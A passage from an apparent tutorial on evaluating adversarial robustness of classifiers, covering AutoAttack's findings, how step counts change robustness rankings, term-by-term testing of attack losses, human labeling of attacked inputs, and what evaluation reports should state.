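Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

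Square Attack can also help detect gradient masking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, flags any model on which Square Attack breaks more inputs than gradient-based attacks do. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard also lists the lowest known accuracy for each defence next to AutoAttack's figure, so readers can see where another attack did better.

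Trying different losses doesn't help if every attack in the set ignores the same part of the defence. In the table of corrected evaluations, JPEG compression kept at least 51% accuracy against APGD with either loss, because the attacks were run on the network without the compression. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and that it only partly succeeded on two of them, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs. The targeted DLR loss is undefined in two-class problems, and for a distance such as DTW the tester has to build a comparable set of attacks from scratch.

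### Rankings that change with the number of steps

Too few attack steps can also put models in the wrong order of robustness. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD, at a fixed $L_2$ budget of 0.25. For ViT-B/16, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% at 10 steps to 8.4% at 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by 2 points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

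The longer attack took about 19 times as much computing time, so they looked for a way to predict these collapses from the short one. They divide an image's margin $M$, and the drops in margin that different attacks cause, by $P$, the drop that the gradient predicts for a single full step:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{P}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P - D_1}{P}, \qquad \rho = \frac{D_k - D_1}{P}$$

$D_1$ is the drop that the single step actually causes, and $D_k$ is the largest drop found with $k$ steps. The attack fails if $\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho$ is above zero. Suppose the margin is 3, the predicted drop is 2, one step lowers the margin by 1.2 and ten steps lower it by 2.6. Then $\lambda = 1.5$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.7$, so the expression equals 0.2. Multiplying by the predicted drop of 2 gives the remaining margin, 0.4.

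Only $\rho$, called drift, depends on the number of steps. If ten steps already do much better than one, 200 steps will probably do better still. Across the 42 networks, the rank correlation between median drift at ten steps and the later loss of robustness was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The survival rate at ten steps had a correlation of −0.006, so it did not predict the loss. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 networks, picking those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Picking those with the highest survival rate would find 5, about as many as random choice.

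These results mostly concern undefended networks. Four adversarially trained networks showed no collapse at this small budget. Huang and colleagues kept only the one-step result and the final point of each PGD run, so some images counted as survivors may have been broken at an intermediate step. Even 200 steps weren't always enough. In five of the networks, they looked at images that had survived 200 steps but had both large drift and a large shortfall $\kappa$, and running 500 steps broke 27.9% of them.

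### Testing a custom loss term by term

The value of each loss term shows how far the attack has progressed, and the size of its gradient determines how much the term influences the next step. A term with a large value has no effect on that step if its gradient is zero, so a tester should plot both quantities for every term at each iteration.

Sign steps make the problem worse when one term dominates the loss. Suppose the classification term has the gradient (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and a smoothness penalty has (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3). They add up to (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the penalty reverses the direction of only the last value. With a tenth of the weight, it reverses none, and the step is the same as without the penalty. It helps to add a line to the plot showing the share of input values whose direction changes when the tester leaves a term out.

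The plot can also show that two terms conflict, because one rises whenever the other falls. Tramèr and colleagues describe a potential conflict in an attack on a speech defence. The defence transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. One term in the attacker's loss pulls the full transcript towards a chosen sentence. The other could pull the partial transcript towards the model's current output for the whole recording, but that output may still be wrong, and the two terms would then conflict. Tramèr and colleagues instead pulled both transcripts towards the chosen sentence from the start, and the attack always succeeded. They had expected to need separate weights for the two terms, but equal weights were enough.

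The next test is to remove one term at a time and rerun the attack on the same inputs from the same starting points. Here are some invented results for an attack on a time series:

| Loss | Success rate | $L_2$ distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 70% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 85% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Without the distance penalty | 71% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The smoothness penalty lowers the success rate by 15 points and barely makes the change smoother, so it needs a different weight or should be removed. The distance penalty hardly affects the success rate and shrinks the change to less than a third of its size. Removing a term also shifts the balance among the others, so the tester should retune their weights before drawing a firm conclusion.

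The same approach can simplify an attack on a complicated model. One of the thirteen defences added up four scores for each class. Tramèr and colleagues compared the scores across classes and found that only one of the four varied enough to matter. Attacking that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Other distances and human labels

Scoring a finished attack by a distance it didn't minimise shows the trade-offs it made, such as EAD's large changes to single pixels. Such scores can also reveal that an attack is broken. The original evaluation of k-WTA measured robustness within an $L_\infty$ budget, but some of its attacks minimised $L_2$. Those attacks should have done much worse than the ones designed for $L_\infty$, but the results were often within a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues saw this as one of several signs that the evaluation was unreliable.

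Keeping a modified input within a distance limit does not guarantee that its true label stays the same. One defence was reported to keep more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit. At 55 pixels, some of the model's apparent errors could therefore be correct readings of a new digit.

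The only direct way to check whether an attack preserved an input's true class is to ask people. They should see attacked and clean inputs in random order, without the originals, and label each one. Asking whether an input looks altered is a separate test, like the listening tests for speech. Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly and an attack changes its answer on 60 of them, but people say that 15 of those 60 now belong to another class. The attack has produced 45 valid errors, so robust accuracy is 55% instead of 40%.

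### What to report

Missing details can make a result impossible to interpret. Hu and colleagues' paper never defined its version of PGD, so readers had no way to know that it left out the sign. In another of the thirteen papers, the main text and the appendix described two different attacks, and only the source code showed which one the inventors had used. To make an attack loss reproducible, a report should state:

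- the full formula, including signs, every weight and constant, how the tester chose them, and whether each term uses logits or probabilities
- which label the loss refers to, and how the results count inputs that the model already got wrong
- the distance, the budget, and the units and scaling of the input
- the starting point, step size, number of steps and restarts, and whether the attack normalises the gradient or takes its sign
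- whether the attack returns the last step or the best one, and how it defines "best"
- the software library and version, the numerical precision and the random seeds
- the number of inputs, the success rate next to any average distance, and accuracy across a range of budgets up to a very large one
- the results with each term removed, and how many attacked inputs kept their label according to people
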